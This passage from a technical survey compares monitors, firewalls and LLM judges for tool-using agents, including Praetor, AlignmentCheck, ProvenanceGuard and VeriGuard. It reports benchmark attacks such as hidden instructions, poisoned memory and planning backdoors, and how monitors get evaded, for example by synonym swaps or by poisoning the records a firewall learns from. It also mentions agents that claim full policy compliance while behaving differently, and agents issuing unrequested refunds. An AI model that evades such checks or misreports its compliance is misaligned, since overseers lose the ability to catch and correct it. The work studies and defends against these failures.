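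In a decision process, the "maximum probability of success" assumes that the agent makes the best choice at every step. A low value is therefore a strong warning, but a high value shows only that success is possible. Risk also depends on the agent's choices. Suppose the refund agent in the "working" state can either answer or draft a refund, and a quarter of drafts lead to a violation. The minimum risk is 0, if it never drafts, and the maximum is 0.25, if it always does. The chain's estimate of 0.056 lies between them because it includes how often the agent actually drafts.

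AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no measurements of whether it makes agents safer. The developer also has to define the states by hand. *ATLAS* (2026) automates that step by having a language model propose the states from recorded runs. A learning algorithm then builds a Markov chain.

### A firewall built from harmless runs

In 1996, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed detecting intrusions by recording short sequences of system calls from normal Unix programs and looking for sequences that did not match. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) applies a similar idea to tool calls. Its firewall, Praetor, blocks whatever differs too much from records of harmless runs. These records serve as a list of what the agent may do, so Praetor needs no separate norm.

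A program first compiles the records into a finite automaton. Each state is the latest tool and up to three tools before it, so "refund" after "human approval" is a different state from "refund" straight after "classify". The automaton includes only transitions that occurred in the records, and the program removes states with fewer than three recorded outgoing transitions.

Each transition also limits the call's arguments. Numbers must fall between the smallest and largest recorded values, with some slack. Categories and sensitive text, such as file paths, must match a recorded value exactly. For other text, the program converts each recorded string into a vector that represents its meaning and accepts new strings whose vectors are close enough to the average.

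If the shop's past refunds ranged from 5 to 200 dollars and the slack is 5%, the firewall accepts amounts from 4.75 to 210 dollars. It would block the 400-dollar refund, but only because the amount is unusual. It would allow a 200-dollar refund even if an employee had approved only 40.

Dang tested the firewall on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents. Aegis, the main comparison, scans calls for known attack patterns and tracks unusual activity, but does not check the order of calls. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in three structured workflows: customer service, operating-system tasks and database administration.

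| Defence | All attacks | Data theft over several steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 89.5% |
| Aegis | 12.8% | 35.0% |
| Praetor | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Both | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The order of calls matters most for data theft over several steps, where each call may look harmless on its own. In the customer-service workflow, 42% of these attempts used a tool that never appeared in the records, so a simple list of allowed tools would have stopped them. The other 58% used a known tool at the wrong point.

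The firewall was less effective where agents have more freedom. Attacks succeeded in 8.6% of attempts against a travel planner and 12.6% against a research agent, and the average across all five workflows was 5.6%. The test may also overstate the firewall's effectiveness. The harmless runs came from a different benchmark, ToolBench, so some attacks may have looked unusual only because of their source.

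Free text is a weak point. When Dang replaced words in malicious arguments with synonyms, 18% of the altered versions passed. Requiring exact matches for sensitive arguments reduced this to 0.4%, but this protection depends on the developer listing every sensitive argument.

### A legitimate but rare request

Suppose a customer who has moved abroad asks for half of a refund on a card and half as store credit. An employee approves the request, but Praetor blocks it because the agent has never made that sequence of calls before. A person can approve the sequence afterwards, but the firewall accepts it only after the next rebuild, perhaps that night.

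In Dang's test, 2 of 100 harmless tasks failed because the firewall blocked a necessary call, and rare sequences accounted for about two thirds of the blocked calls. Increasing the number of recorded runs from 500 to 5,000 reduced the failure rate to 0.2%, so more data can solve much of this problem for an agent with a narrow job.

ProbGuard may not detect that the request is rare. If its states record only whether the agent has drafted a refund, the split refund gets the same estimated risk as any other. If the developer adds a state for split refunds, smoothing can cause false alarms. With two possible outcomes and *n* past visits to that state that all ended well, the estimated risk is 1/(*n* + 2), which stays above 0.1 until the eighth harmless visit. AgentGuard estimates risk from raw frequencies, which gives a single visit too much influence. The estimated risk is 0 after one harmless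 visit and 1 after one bad visit.

### A new model version

A check of the workflow graph remains valid when the agent's language model changes, but a behaviour model learned from past runs may not. Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, ran 5,760 compliance tests in 12 regulated fields with three open-weight language models. They changed only the language model and kept the agent's instructions, memory and rules the same. Some, but not all, of these changes significantly altered the agent's decisions. With every model, the agent's output stated that it fully followed the policy, so asking the agent would not have revealed the difference.

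Suppose a new version makes the refund agent draft refunds in 40% of steps from "working" instead of 20%, and finish in 50% instead of 70%. The true risk at "working" rises to 0.4 × 0.25 / 0.9, or about 0.11, above the shop's limit. ProbGuard would still use 0.056 and let the agent continue, because its chain doesn't change after deployment.

AgentGuard would adjust to the new model, but possibly slowly. If it counted 200 drafts in 1,000 steps under the old model and then 40 in 100 under the new one, the combined estimate would be 240 out of 1,100, or about 22%, even though the rate observed under the new model is 40%. Koohestani mentions algorithms for changing environments, which could give recent runs more weight.

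Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools but did not test a new model. With the old automaton, 24% of harmless tasks failed. After people approved 350 new sequences, which Dang estimates would take 8.75 hours, the failure rate fell to 3.8%. These failures get noticed because people complain about blocked calls, whereas nothing shows when a risk estimate is outdated and wrong.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent whenever the provider releases a new model version, and replacing the old baseline before the agent returns to work. This requires knowing that the model has changed, but a provider can point an existing model name at an updated model. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful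 to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Even a dated model name may not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect in all eight runs with a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June. It attributes the difference to an unannounced update, but this is an inference from one case.

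Operators can look for such changes by regularly repeating a fixed set of requests. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple measure, the probability that two consecutive versions of a system choose different outcomes for the same request:

```
D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]
```

If the shop repeats 200 old requests and the outcome changes in 14, *D* is about 7%, which might be only chance. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that repeated runs of the same version disagreed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also summarises their results). The shop therefore needs to repeat the requests with the old version too. *D* also misses changes within an outcome. If both versions choose "refund" but the amount changes from 40 dollars to 400, *D* stays at zero.

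### Past runs that already contained the fault

Suppose the edge from "router" to "refund" existed for months before anyone noticed, and the agent used it to pay small claims without approval. If those runs are in Praetor's records, the automaton will probably contain that path and the firewall will allow it. Removing rare states helps only if the fault was rare, and it also removes rare legitimate requests.

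Dang assumes that the records are clean and recommends producing them in a closed test environment with carefully chosen requests. This also protects against an attacker who gradually feeds the agent bad examples while the developer is collecting records. But the chosen requests are likely to leave out unusual ones that real customers make, so a monitor based on these records could raise more false alarms.

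ProbGuard can learn from past violations which states tend to precede trouble, as long as its conditions identify those violations. Suppose the estimate of 0.25 at "refund drafted" comes from 10 violations in 40 visits, ignoring smoothing. If 7 were unrequested refunds and no condition covers those, the program counts them as runs that finished normally. The estimate falls to 3 in 40, or 0.075, and the monitor never intervenes. AgentGuard would make the same mistake if its states did not distinguish requested refunds from unrequested ones. The developer can correct the counts only by comparing each past refund with what the customer wrote.

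## Checking whether an action serves what the user asked for

An alignment check compares a running agent's actions with what the user asked for and what the operator, such as a shop, authorised. It is meant to catch faults such as the shop's agent issuing an unrequested refund for a late parcel. The refund complies with the shop's rules on approval and amount, and if such refunds are common, it doesn't look unusual either.

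A program could check the rule "refund only if the customer asked for one" exactly if customers had to press a refund button. But in free text, a customer may write, "This is the third late parcel, what are you going to do about it?" Deciding whether that is a request for a refund takes interpretation, which current designs usually leave to another language model.

"Alignment" here means only that an action fits the user's request, whereas in much writing on AI safety it concerns a model's values or goals. An agent that pays an unrequested refund may have misread the user's message. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) covers only agents that misunderstand a user or assume too much, without malicious intent. An action that passes the check fits the request, but this is no evidence that the model has good values.

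### A second model as judge

The most direct design gives a second language model the user's request and the agent's record and asks it whether the record still fits the request. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge, AlignmentCheck, which Meta released in an open-source security package. AlignmentCheck reviews the whole run so far, including the agent's stated reasoning, plans and tool calls.

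In one example, an agent planning a beach holiday reads a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to another address. When the agent starts to summarise the chat history, the judge should recognise that this has nothing to do with the holiday and stop the run before the agent sends anything. The agent's stated reasoning can give this kind of early warning, although it is an imperfect record of why the agent acted.

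On Meta's own benchmark of hijacked agents, AlignmentCheck caught over 80% of the attacks and raised false alarms in fewer than 4% of harmless cases. Chennabasappa and colleagues also applied it to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return. The attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 2.9%, and the task completion rate fell from 47.7% to 43.1%. The completion rate could fall only if AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged completed tasks, so it must have flagged nearly one in ten of the successful harmless runs, more than twice its false-alarm rate on Meta's benchmark. The AgentDojo attacks also all used one technique and, because the runs were recorded, could not adapt to AlignmentCheck.

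*The Task Shield* (2024), an earlier design, applies a more specific test. A language model extracts the instructions that reach the agent and scores whether each one contributes to the user's goals. This works better than looking for a literal match. A customer who asks where a parcel is doesn't mention looking up order 1182, but the lookup helps to answer the question and a refund does not. However, an action can contribute to a goal and still go too far. For example, the agent might refund a whole set of six cups when the customer complained about one. According to the paper, weaker models may do the scoring badly and attackers could adapt to it. The experiments covered one benchmark and one family of models.

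### Tracing an action back to its evidence

She and colleagues break the judgement into smaller questions about provenance, meaning where something came from. Their program, ProvenanceGuard, receives the user's request *q*, the documentation of the tools, and the history *h* of earlier calls and their results. When the agent proposes to call a tool *t* with arguments *a*, the call must meet three conditions:

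- **Tool.** The tool is relevant to some subtask *s* that contributes to *q*. If the user asks the agent to request 30 dollars from Daniel, a call that sends Daniel money fails.
- **Arguments.** The arguments suit *s*, and each one that should come from the context has a source in *q* or *h*. An amount of 300 dollars fails if the user wrote 30. An amount of 1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at 850.
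- **Interpretation.** No different call meets the first two conditions for the same subtask. If the user says only "handle it" about a payment request, paying and declining both qualify, so the agent should ask.

The last condition can be written as ¬∃(*t*′, *a*′): (*t*′, *a*′) ≢ (*t*, *a*) ∧ Admissible(*t*′, *a*′), where a call is admissible if it meets the first two conditions. Taken literally, if a user asks for a meeting "some time on Tuesday" and deliberately leaves the exact time open, this definition would classify any choice of time as misaligned.

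ProvenanceGuard asks a language model these questions in stages and blocks the tool call at the first failure. It skips tools that only read information. In the last stage, it hides the proposed call from the model so that the model can't just find reasons for the agent's choice. It does not check text the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, so it would miss a reply that promises the customer too much.

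For the refund agent, the argument check should catch a refund of 400 dollars if the only amount in the context is 40. But if the order cost 400 dollars, that amount also appears in the history, and the model has to detect that the order price is the wrong source for the refund. A rule that compares the refund with the approved amount doesn't have this problem.

The program could miss the unrequested refund, even though a refund does not help to locate a parcel and so should fail the first condition. The program takes the subtask from the agent's own plan and checks only whether the tool suits it. If that subtask is "compensate the customer for the delay", the refund tool is suitable, and both the order number and the 40 dollars appear in the history. She and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong plan can justify an action that conflicts with the request. They kept the agent's plan because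 inferring a separate one would take longer and could introduce new mistakes.

A source in the history may also be untrustworthy. If a parcel-tracking page contains an attacker's account number, that number has a source, even though neither the shop nor its customers supplied it. She and her colleagues leave attacks outside their scope. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace agents' evidence, says that a provenance check can establish, among other things, whether sensitive fields come from trusted sources.

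### ProvenanceGuard against a plain judge

The researchers tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 language models on recorded runs from two benchmarks. They took 388 runs by GPT-4 from WorkBench, 62 of which included an action that differed from the expected ones. They also had GPT-5 attempt requests from Agent-SafetyBench that lacked necessary information. Two of the researchers labelled the resulting runs and, after discussion, classed 148 as misaligned and 34 as aligned.

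The plain judge received definitions of the three kinds of misalignment and gave its verdict in one step. A middle version asked about provenance, but also in one step. The table shows averages over the 11 models:

| | Plain judge | Provenance questions in one step | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
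| Aligned runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The largest improvement was on Agent-SafetyBench, where the agent guessed what an incomplete request meant in nearly all the misaligned runs. This is good evidence that ProvenanceGuard detects incomplete requests, but weaker evidence that it detects wrong tools or wrong arguments, which are more common in WorkBench.

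With the strongest models, ProvenanceGuard's benefit on WorkBench was mostly fewer interruptions. As a plain judge, GPT-5 missed 2.3% of the misaligned runs but interrupted 45.2% of the successful ones. With ProvenanceGuard, it missed 7.4% and interrupted 13.2%. A shop that loses little from a wrong action would prefer the second result, but one that pays out large sums might not. Some of the interruptions may have been justified, because a run can count as successful when the agent correctly guessed what an incomplete request meant.

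She and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in interruptions of aligned runs. They acknowledge that this means little with only 34 such runs, and the rate did rise for 8 of the 11 models. The runs were also short, averaging about two steps. A 50-step run would give the checker many more chances to raise a false alarm.

ProvenanceGuard used an average of 3.6 model calls per case and cost about 1.1 cents per case, compared with 0.3 cents for the plain judge. A check took 2.9 seconds with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own hardware. A customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice the delay, since the agent already waits for an employee.

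### Requests that conflict with the operator's limits

An action can do what the user wants and still be wrong. Suppose a customer asks the agent to pay a refund into a friend's bank account, which the shop doesn't allow. AlignmentCheck treats the user's original request as the authorised objective, so the payment would look correct.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an Intent Profile, a structured record of what the operator wants the agent to do. A language model compiles it from the organisation's policies, the agent's role description, and the developer's configuration. The profile lists the agent's purpose, its authorised tasks and workflows, the conditions for using each tool, the data it may use, and what it must refuse. The authorised workflows could also link the profile to static verification of the workflow graph.

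When the sources conflict, the organisation's policy overrides the role description, which overrides the developer's configuration. A lower source can fill a gap but cannot permit what a higher one forbids. If the shop's policy bans payments to third parties, a developer's instruction to "pay refunds wherever the customer prefers" does not lift the ban. The user's request is not ranked because the judge evaluates it against the profile.

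Let *C*(*a*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *P*) equal 1 if the agent's behaviour *a*ₜ, in the context *h*ₜ, is consistent with the profile *P*, and 0 otherwise. A run preserves the operator's intent if *C* equals 1 at every step. A run can therefore preserve that intent even if it contains a forbidden request or a hidden instruction, as long as the agent refuses the request or ignores the instruction.

Copty and colleagues sort requests into four classes. For the shop, a request for a refund on a broken lamp is benign. An innocent request for help with a tax return is out of scope. Deliberately using the agent as a free translation service is abusive, and trying to extract other customers' addresses is malicious.

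They tested whether a judge could correctly classify 887 synthetic requests to 35 invented agents. They scored it by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's positive answers that are correct. The average F1 over the four classes was 45% with the original policies and configuration, and 79% with the profile. For out-of-scope requests, F1 rose from 8% to 76%, mostly because the judge stopped accepting them as benign. The original documents already contained the information, so organising it seems to have helped a great deal. However, the same model, MAI-Thinking-1, extracted the profiles and screened the benchmark's samples. The profiles and the benchmark may therefore reflect the same assumptions about where each agent's job ends, which would make the judge look better than it is.

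Copty and colleagues also compared the profile with AlignmentCheck on 10,536 AgentDojo runs. This test has firmer ground truth, because a program inspects the simulated environment to determine whether an attack succeeded. Each judge gave every run a score from 0 to 1. The table gives precision and recall at an alarm threshold of 0.5. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen other run.

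| Judge | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | 65.3% | 70.1% | 84.3% |
| Run and agent's configuration | 68.4% | 91.4% | 89.7% |
| Run and Intent Profile | 75.9% | 93.3% | 94.9% |
| AlignmentCheck | 95.9% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

The profile has the higher AUROC but is not the better alarm at this threshold. It caught two percentage points more of the attacks than AlignmentCheck, but about a quarter of its alarms were false, compared with about 4% of AlignmentCheck's. AlignmentCheck's F1 was also higher, at 93.5% against 83.8%. Copty and colleagues argue that AUROC is the fairer measure because the judges' scores have no common scale, and they report that the profile does particularly well when few false alarms are acceptable. To benefit from that, an operator would have to find a suitable threshold on its own data. AlignmentCheck normally outputs only yes or no, and Copty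 and colleagues modified it to produce a score, which may have lowered its AUROC.

The test shows little about false alarms in ordinary use, because only 97 of the runs contained no attack and nearly all the other runs counted as negatives were failed attacks. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was both the agent and the judge.

This judge also works too late to stop a payment, because it reviews completed runs. The judge that works earlier classifies the request and its context, not each tool call. Neither is well suited to catching the unrequested refund. The earlier judge would be classifying a question about where a parcel is, which is benign. The judge that reviews completed runs would need a profile recording that a customer must ask for a refund first, because paying refunds is part of the agent's job.

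### Measuring distance from the current goal

A checker can also calculate how far each step is from the goal and call a language model only when the distance is large. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a distance score in a program that repairs failed runs. The program diagnoses what went wrong, gives the agent guidance for another attempt, and supervises that attempt.

AgentTether converts the active goal (the original task plus the repair guidance) and the agent's current action into vectors that represent their meaning, then measures how dissimilar they are. The alarm threshold is 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.55 for gathering information, and 0.50 for everything else, so destructive actions raise an alarm at a smaller deviation. A language model then confirms the high-risk cases.

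When the program checks a step after a tool has returned its result, it uses a moving average so that a single exploratory step doesn't trigger an alarm. If *d*ₖ is the score at step *k*, the average is

```
m_k = 0.3 × d_k + 0.7 × m_(k−1)
```

If the average is 0.30 and the next action scores 0.80, the average rises to 0.45, which is still below the ordinary threshold. A second action with the same score raises the average to 0.555, which is above the threshold.

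Similarity of meaning is a rough measure of whether an action serves a request. "Refund the customer for the late parcel" and "tell the customer where the late parcel is" may have similar vectors because they share a topic, and changing 40 dollars to 400 barely changes a sentence's vector. The check also runs after the tool does, so it can influence the agent's next step but cannot prevent a refund.

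The main evidence for supervising the agent comes from 83 banking tasks that an agent had failed at first. Guidance alone repaired 39 of them, and guidance with supervision repaired 49. Adding supervision repaired 13 tasks that guidance alone did not, but 3 tasks succeeded only without it. In those 3, AgentTether intervened about 29 times per task, compared with 11 in the 13 it repaired, and the agent kept making new plans instead of carrying out the necessary action. Most interventions in the 13 repaired tasks were reminders about outstanding steps, so the result is weak evidence about the drift score, for which Zhao and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rate.

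### Users who change their minds

Customers often revise a request before the agent has finished. A customer may write "refund order 1182" and then "actually, send me a replacement instead". A judge that compares actions with the first message would wrongly allow the refund and flag the replacement.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) represents the user's current wishes as a set *G* of goals. The user can add, delete or replace a goal. Replacing *g* with *g*′ gives the new set (*G* \ {*g*}) ∪ {*g*′}. The paper's benchmark, IntentFlux, turns tasks with known answers into conversations that contain such changes, and tests whether goals the user has dropped still affect the agent's answer.

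Eight models from 2026 each fully solved between 58% and 64% of 125 tasks, which included coding, mathematics and tool use, when they received the final request directly. They solved between 18% and 26% when they had to work out the same request from a conversation with many changes. The length of the conversation explains only a small part of this drop. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for a long conversation without changes, and 0.469 for one of the same length with changes.

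In tests with one model, a program that updated an explicit list of the current requirements before the agent answered raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549. Summarising the conversation had little effect, probably because a summary can keep an outdated requirement alongside the new one.

These experiments test how well models solve tasks, and judging actions may be easier. But an alignment check needs the same list, because it must know the user's current request to compare an action with it. The list must also change only when the user changes it. If the program accepted changes from any text in the conversation, an attacker could write "the customer now prefers payment to this account" on a web page, and the payment would pass the check.

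*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who may change their goals without telling the agent and who lose patience if it asks too many questions. An agent that asked no questions completed 49.9% of the retail tasks, while the best agent that asked questions completed 71.6%. After a change of goal, the same two agents succeeded in 33.3% and 61.9% of cases. On an online shopping benchmark, asking questions produced a much smaller gain, from 52.5% to 58.0%.

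No checker can compare an action with a wish that the user hasn't expressed, so the remedy is to ask the user. This problem may not be rare. Zhang, Chao and colleagues examined 16,596 conversations with a deployed agent and found some mismatch of intent in 23.7% of those on which two judges strictly agreed. That figure depends on how well the platform had inferred what users wanted. The conversations with a mismatch needed more tool calls and received lower ratings.

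### The objection that the judge is fallible too

All of these designs rely at some point on a language model or a learned measure of meaning, and none can guarantee a correct verdict. The reasons for doubting that the agent's model understands the customer may also apply to the model that checks it.

Published error rates give this objection some support. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tests Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier for harmful content, as a judge of agents' actions. It caught 85% of the violations in a curated set but only 54% of the attacks in AgentDojo, and it blocked about 10% of acceptable cases in each. A judge that detects harmful text may be poor at recognising a harmless-looking call that the user did not ask for.

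*StepGuard* (2026) reports the errors a judge makes when it reviews each call before execution. Of 307 false alarms, 43.6% concerned harmless uses of sensitive tools, so a refund agent, whose main job is to use such a tool, may be especially prone to them. The 268 misses had more varied causes, including malicious intent that the judge overlooked, misunderstood tools, and risks that built up over several steps.

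False alarms also become a larger problem when real faults are rare. Suppose 10 of the shop's 1,000 daily runs are misaligned and the judge has ProvenanceGuard's average detection and false-alarm rates on Agent-SafetyBench. It would catch nearly all 10 but also interrupt about 144 correct runs. Only about one alarm in 16 would be real, and employees might soon approve flagged runs without checking them.

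A judge can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. If the agent pays an unrequested refund in 5% of runs and the judge misses a fifth of these, an unrequested refund gets through in 1% of runs. This holds only if the judge misses a fifth of the mistakes this particular agent makes. A judge built on the same model as the agent may misread the same messages and let far more through. Zhao and colleagues use a different family of models for their verifier partly for this reason.

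Smaller questions also make mistakes easier to find. When ProvenanceGuard blocks a call because an amount has no source, an employee can look for the source, which is much easier than assessing a bare verdict of "misaligned". In experiments by She and colleagues, the provenance questions also reduced misses.

The strongest reply is that this norm often has no exact check to use instead. The shop can still limit the damage from a wrong verdict. If the judge flags a refund as possibly unwanted, the agent can ask the customer before it pays. A false alarm then leads to only one unnecessary question. If the judge wrongly lets a refund through, the exact rules on approval and amount still apply, provided that its verdict can never override them.

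## Ways to join the static check and the runtime check

The shop could run the graph check, the amount rule and the alignment judge as separate programs that exchange nothing. It would still catch more faults than with any one of them. But one check can also produce something that another can use, and designs that join them differ mainly in what that is:

| What one check passes to the other | What the pairing adds |
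|---|---|
| The policy | Developers translate each norm once and apply it to both the graph and the run |
| A filter program with a proof | The filter obeys its contract for every input, not only for tested ones |
| A list of what static analysis could not prove | The monitor has less to watch |
| The model used in the proof | The monitor can detect when the proof no longer applies |
| A plan written for one request | Static checking becomes possible for agents without a fixed graph |
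| Records of failed runs | A person or a program can repair the workflow |

### One policy for the graph and the live events

In *Agentproof*, Xavier and colleagues compile each policy into one automaton and use it for both checks. Before deployment, a program searches the automaton together with the workflow graph. During a run, each live event moves the same automaton to its next state. If the automaton reaches a violation, the software warns, blocks, halts the run or escalates, depending on the level the developer set. The monitor processes 1,000 events in about 4 milliseconds.

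Xavier and colleagues tried the live mode on an incident-response workflow, a compliance review and a change-control process. They ran one safe and two unsafe traces through each. The three safe traces passed, and the monitor halted, blocked or escalated the six unsafe ones. Nine traces are enough to show that the mechanism works, but too few to show how well it would do on real runs.

The live monitor doesn't depend on the extracted graph, so it can catch an early refund even if the extractor missed an edge or the framework added an agent during the run.

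However, a mistake in the policy affects both modes. The published rule for deployments accepts a deployment that comes before its approval, both on the graph and on live events. Both checks use the same automaton, so their results are not independent. If a second person had written the monitor from the English sentence, the two checks might have disagreed, which would have exposed the error.

The same word can also mean different things in the static and runtime checks. On the graph, "approval" means only a visit to the node "human approval", whereas a live event can record that the employee said yes. If a developer swaps the edges leaving that node, so that refusals lead to refunds, the live monitor can stop the first such refund, provided its policy requires a granted approval.

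### Proving that the filter is correct

A rule is also a program, and it may contain bugs. *VeriGuard*, which researchers at Google published in October 2025, has a language model write the rule's code and then tries to prove the code correct before using it. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe these steps:

1. The developer writes a security request in English and describes the agent's task and data.
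2. A language model writes a policy function in Python, a list of the arguments that the function needs, and a set of constraints that it should satisfy.
3. A model looks for ambiguities and hidden assumptions in the constraints. The developer resolves them, or, if nobody is available, the model chooses the most plausible reading.
4. A model writes unit tests, and the program revises the function until it passes them or reaches a maximum number of attempts.
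5. A model turns the constraints into preconditions and postconditions. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function satisfies them, and any error goes back to the model for another revision.
6. During a run, a language model extracts the arguments from the agent's input and output. The function then permits or denies the action.

The proof in step 5 establishes a Hoare triple, {*C*pre} *p* {*C*post}: if the preconditions are true when the function *p* starts, the postconditions are true when it ends. For the shop, the model might first write this function:

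```
def policy(arguments):
    if arguments["refund"] > arguments["approved"]:
        return False, "Refund exceeds the approved amount"
    return True, "Refund matches the approved amount"
```

The shop's norm gives the postcondition "if the function returns True, the refund equals the approved amount". The proof fails because the function permits a refund of 30 dollars when an employee approved 40. Once the model replaces `>` with `!=`, the proof succeeds, which means the function doesn't wrongly permit a refund for any pair of amounts. A tester who tried only refunds of 40 and 400 dollars would have missed the bug.

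The proof covers the function but not the numbers it receives. If the model in step 6 reads "40" from the approval and uses it for both arguments, the function permits a refund of 400 dollars. Miculicich and colleagues use a language model here because an agent's data may be unstructured. A refund call already has a field for the amount, so the shop could copy the amount with ordinary code and avoid this risk.

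The constraints also come from a language model, which may misunderstand the request. Nagini would then prove that the function satisfies the wrong rule. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check the constraints by hand.

They tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench with four kinds of attack: instructions in the prompt, instructions in data from tools, poisoned memory, and backdoors in the agent's planning. They compared it with a plain guardrail, a language model that received the same information and judged directly whether an action complied with the policy. Both reduced the attack success rate to zero for all four models, so the difference was in how many tasks the agent still completed:

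| Agent's model | Attack success, no defence | Tasks completed, plain guardrail | Tasks completed, VeriGuard | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 46.2% | 63.3% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 51.5% | 67.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 49.1% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 68.4% | 85.1% | 99.8% |

The guardrail's figures are the means of its results for the four attacks. The averages printed in the paper for Gemini 2.5 Flash (40.2%) and GPT-4.1 (44.6%) are lower than these means, so they exaggerate VeriGuard's advantage.

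Part of that advantage may have little to do with proofs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Miculicich and colleagues also varied what VeriGuard does after it detects a violation:

| Response | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Name the violated policy and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
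| Stop the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Asking for a new plan, rather than only stopping the call, added almost 19 percentage points, slightly more than VeriGuard's lead over the guardrail with that model. If the guardrail used a blunter response, that alone could explain VeriGuard's lead. The request also gives the agent a second chance, which may be why it completed slightly more tasks under attack with VeriGuard than with no attack.

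Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time. The generated policy function alone reduced the average attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%. They report that the rate reached zero before they added formal verification, so the benchmark doesn't show that the proof stopped any attacks. The reason to include the proof is that it covers inputs that neither the benchmark nor the unit tests contained.

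On a benchmark of access to hospital databases, VeriGuard made no mistakes. On another, where web agents must refuse certain users, it caught 99% to 100% of the violations. But only 91% to 95% of its refusals were correct, compared with 99% for AGrail, a guardrail that builds up its checks as it runs. Miculicich and colleagues argue that missed violations matter more than wrong refusals. That is reasonable for payments but less so for an agent that mostly answers questions.

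A proof can also cover the whole layer of software between the model and the outside world. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) treats the model as an oracle that may output any action of the permitted types, so the layer must enforce the policy for every possible output. *Lean4Agent* makes the opposite assumption, that a language-model step can be relied on to deliver its postconditions. The assumption in *Containment Verification* is safer because the proof still holds if the model is changed or a prompt injection succeeds.

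Moon and Varshney's guarantee covers properties that depend only on events at the boundary, action arguments and recorded state. For example, it covers "the refund equals the approved amount" if the layer stores approvals, but it covers "the customer asked for a refund" only if another program first turns the customer's message into a recorded fact.

### Monitoring only what remains unproved

Eric Bodden, Patrick Lam and Laurie Hendren developed Clara around 2010 for ordinary Java programs. The developer supplies a rule, such as "never write to a connection after closing it", as a finite automaton. A conventional monitor inserts code wherever the program opens, closes or writes to a connection. Before the program runs, Clara analyses it with increasingly precise methods and removes the inserted code wherever it can prove that the operation there cannot contribute to a violation. The remaining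 code is called the residual monitor.

In experiments, Clara proved that the program satisfied the rule in about two thirds of cases, which left nothing to monitor. In most of the others, the residual monitor was much faster than the full one and still caught every violation.

A workflow graph allows the same division of labour. Suppose the shop keeps the edge from "router" to "refund" for claims of up to 10 dollars, and changes its norm to "no refund above 10 dollars before approval". The joint search can prove that refunds on the path through "human approval" comply, assuming that a refusal never leads to "refund". It cannot prove this for refunds that come straight from the router, because the graph contains no amounts. A residual monitor would therefore check only whether refunds that come straight from the router exceed 10 dollars.

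This saves the shop almost no time. A Java program may use a connection millions of times, so removing a check can make it noticeably faster. But an agent makes only a few tool calls per run and waits seconds for the model between them, while checking a simple rule adds well under a millisecond. The method becomes worthwhile when the check is slow or often wrong. An alignment judge can take several seconds, costs money and sometimes interrupts correct runs, so the shop benefits from skipping it wherever that is safe.

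A residual monitor also adds a risk, because the developer may switch off a check where it is needed if the extractor missed an edge. When the graph search and the live monitor both check the whole norm, the monitor can still catch a violation on that edge. Clara avoids the risk by analysing a superset of what the program can do. Extractors for agent workflows do not always achieve that, since *AgentFlow* missed tools that the code attached during a run. A sensible compromise is to keep running every rule that needs little computation and use the static result only to limit the checks that need a lot.

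### Checking that the proof still applies

A proof about a model does not apply to a system that behaves differently from the model. In 2014, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer addressed this problem for cars, robots and other software-controlled machines. Their method, ModelPlex, uses a verified model to derive a monitor that checks whether the real system still behaves as the model allows.

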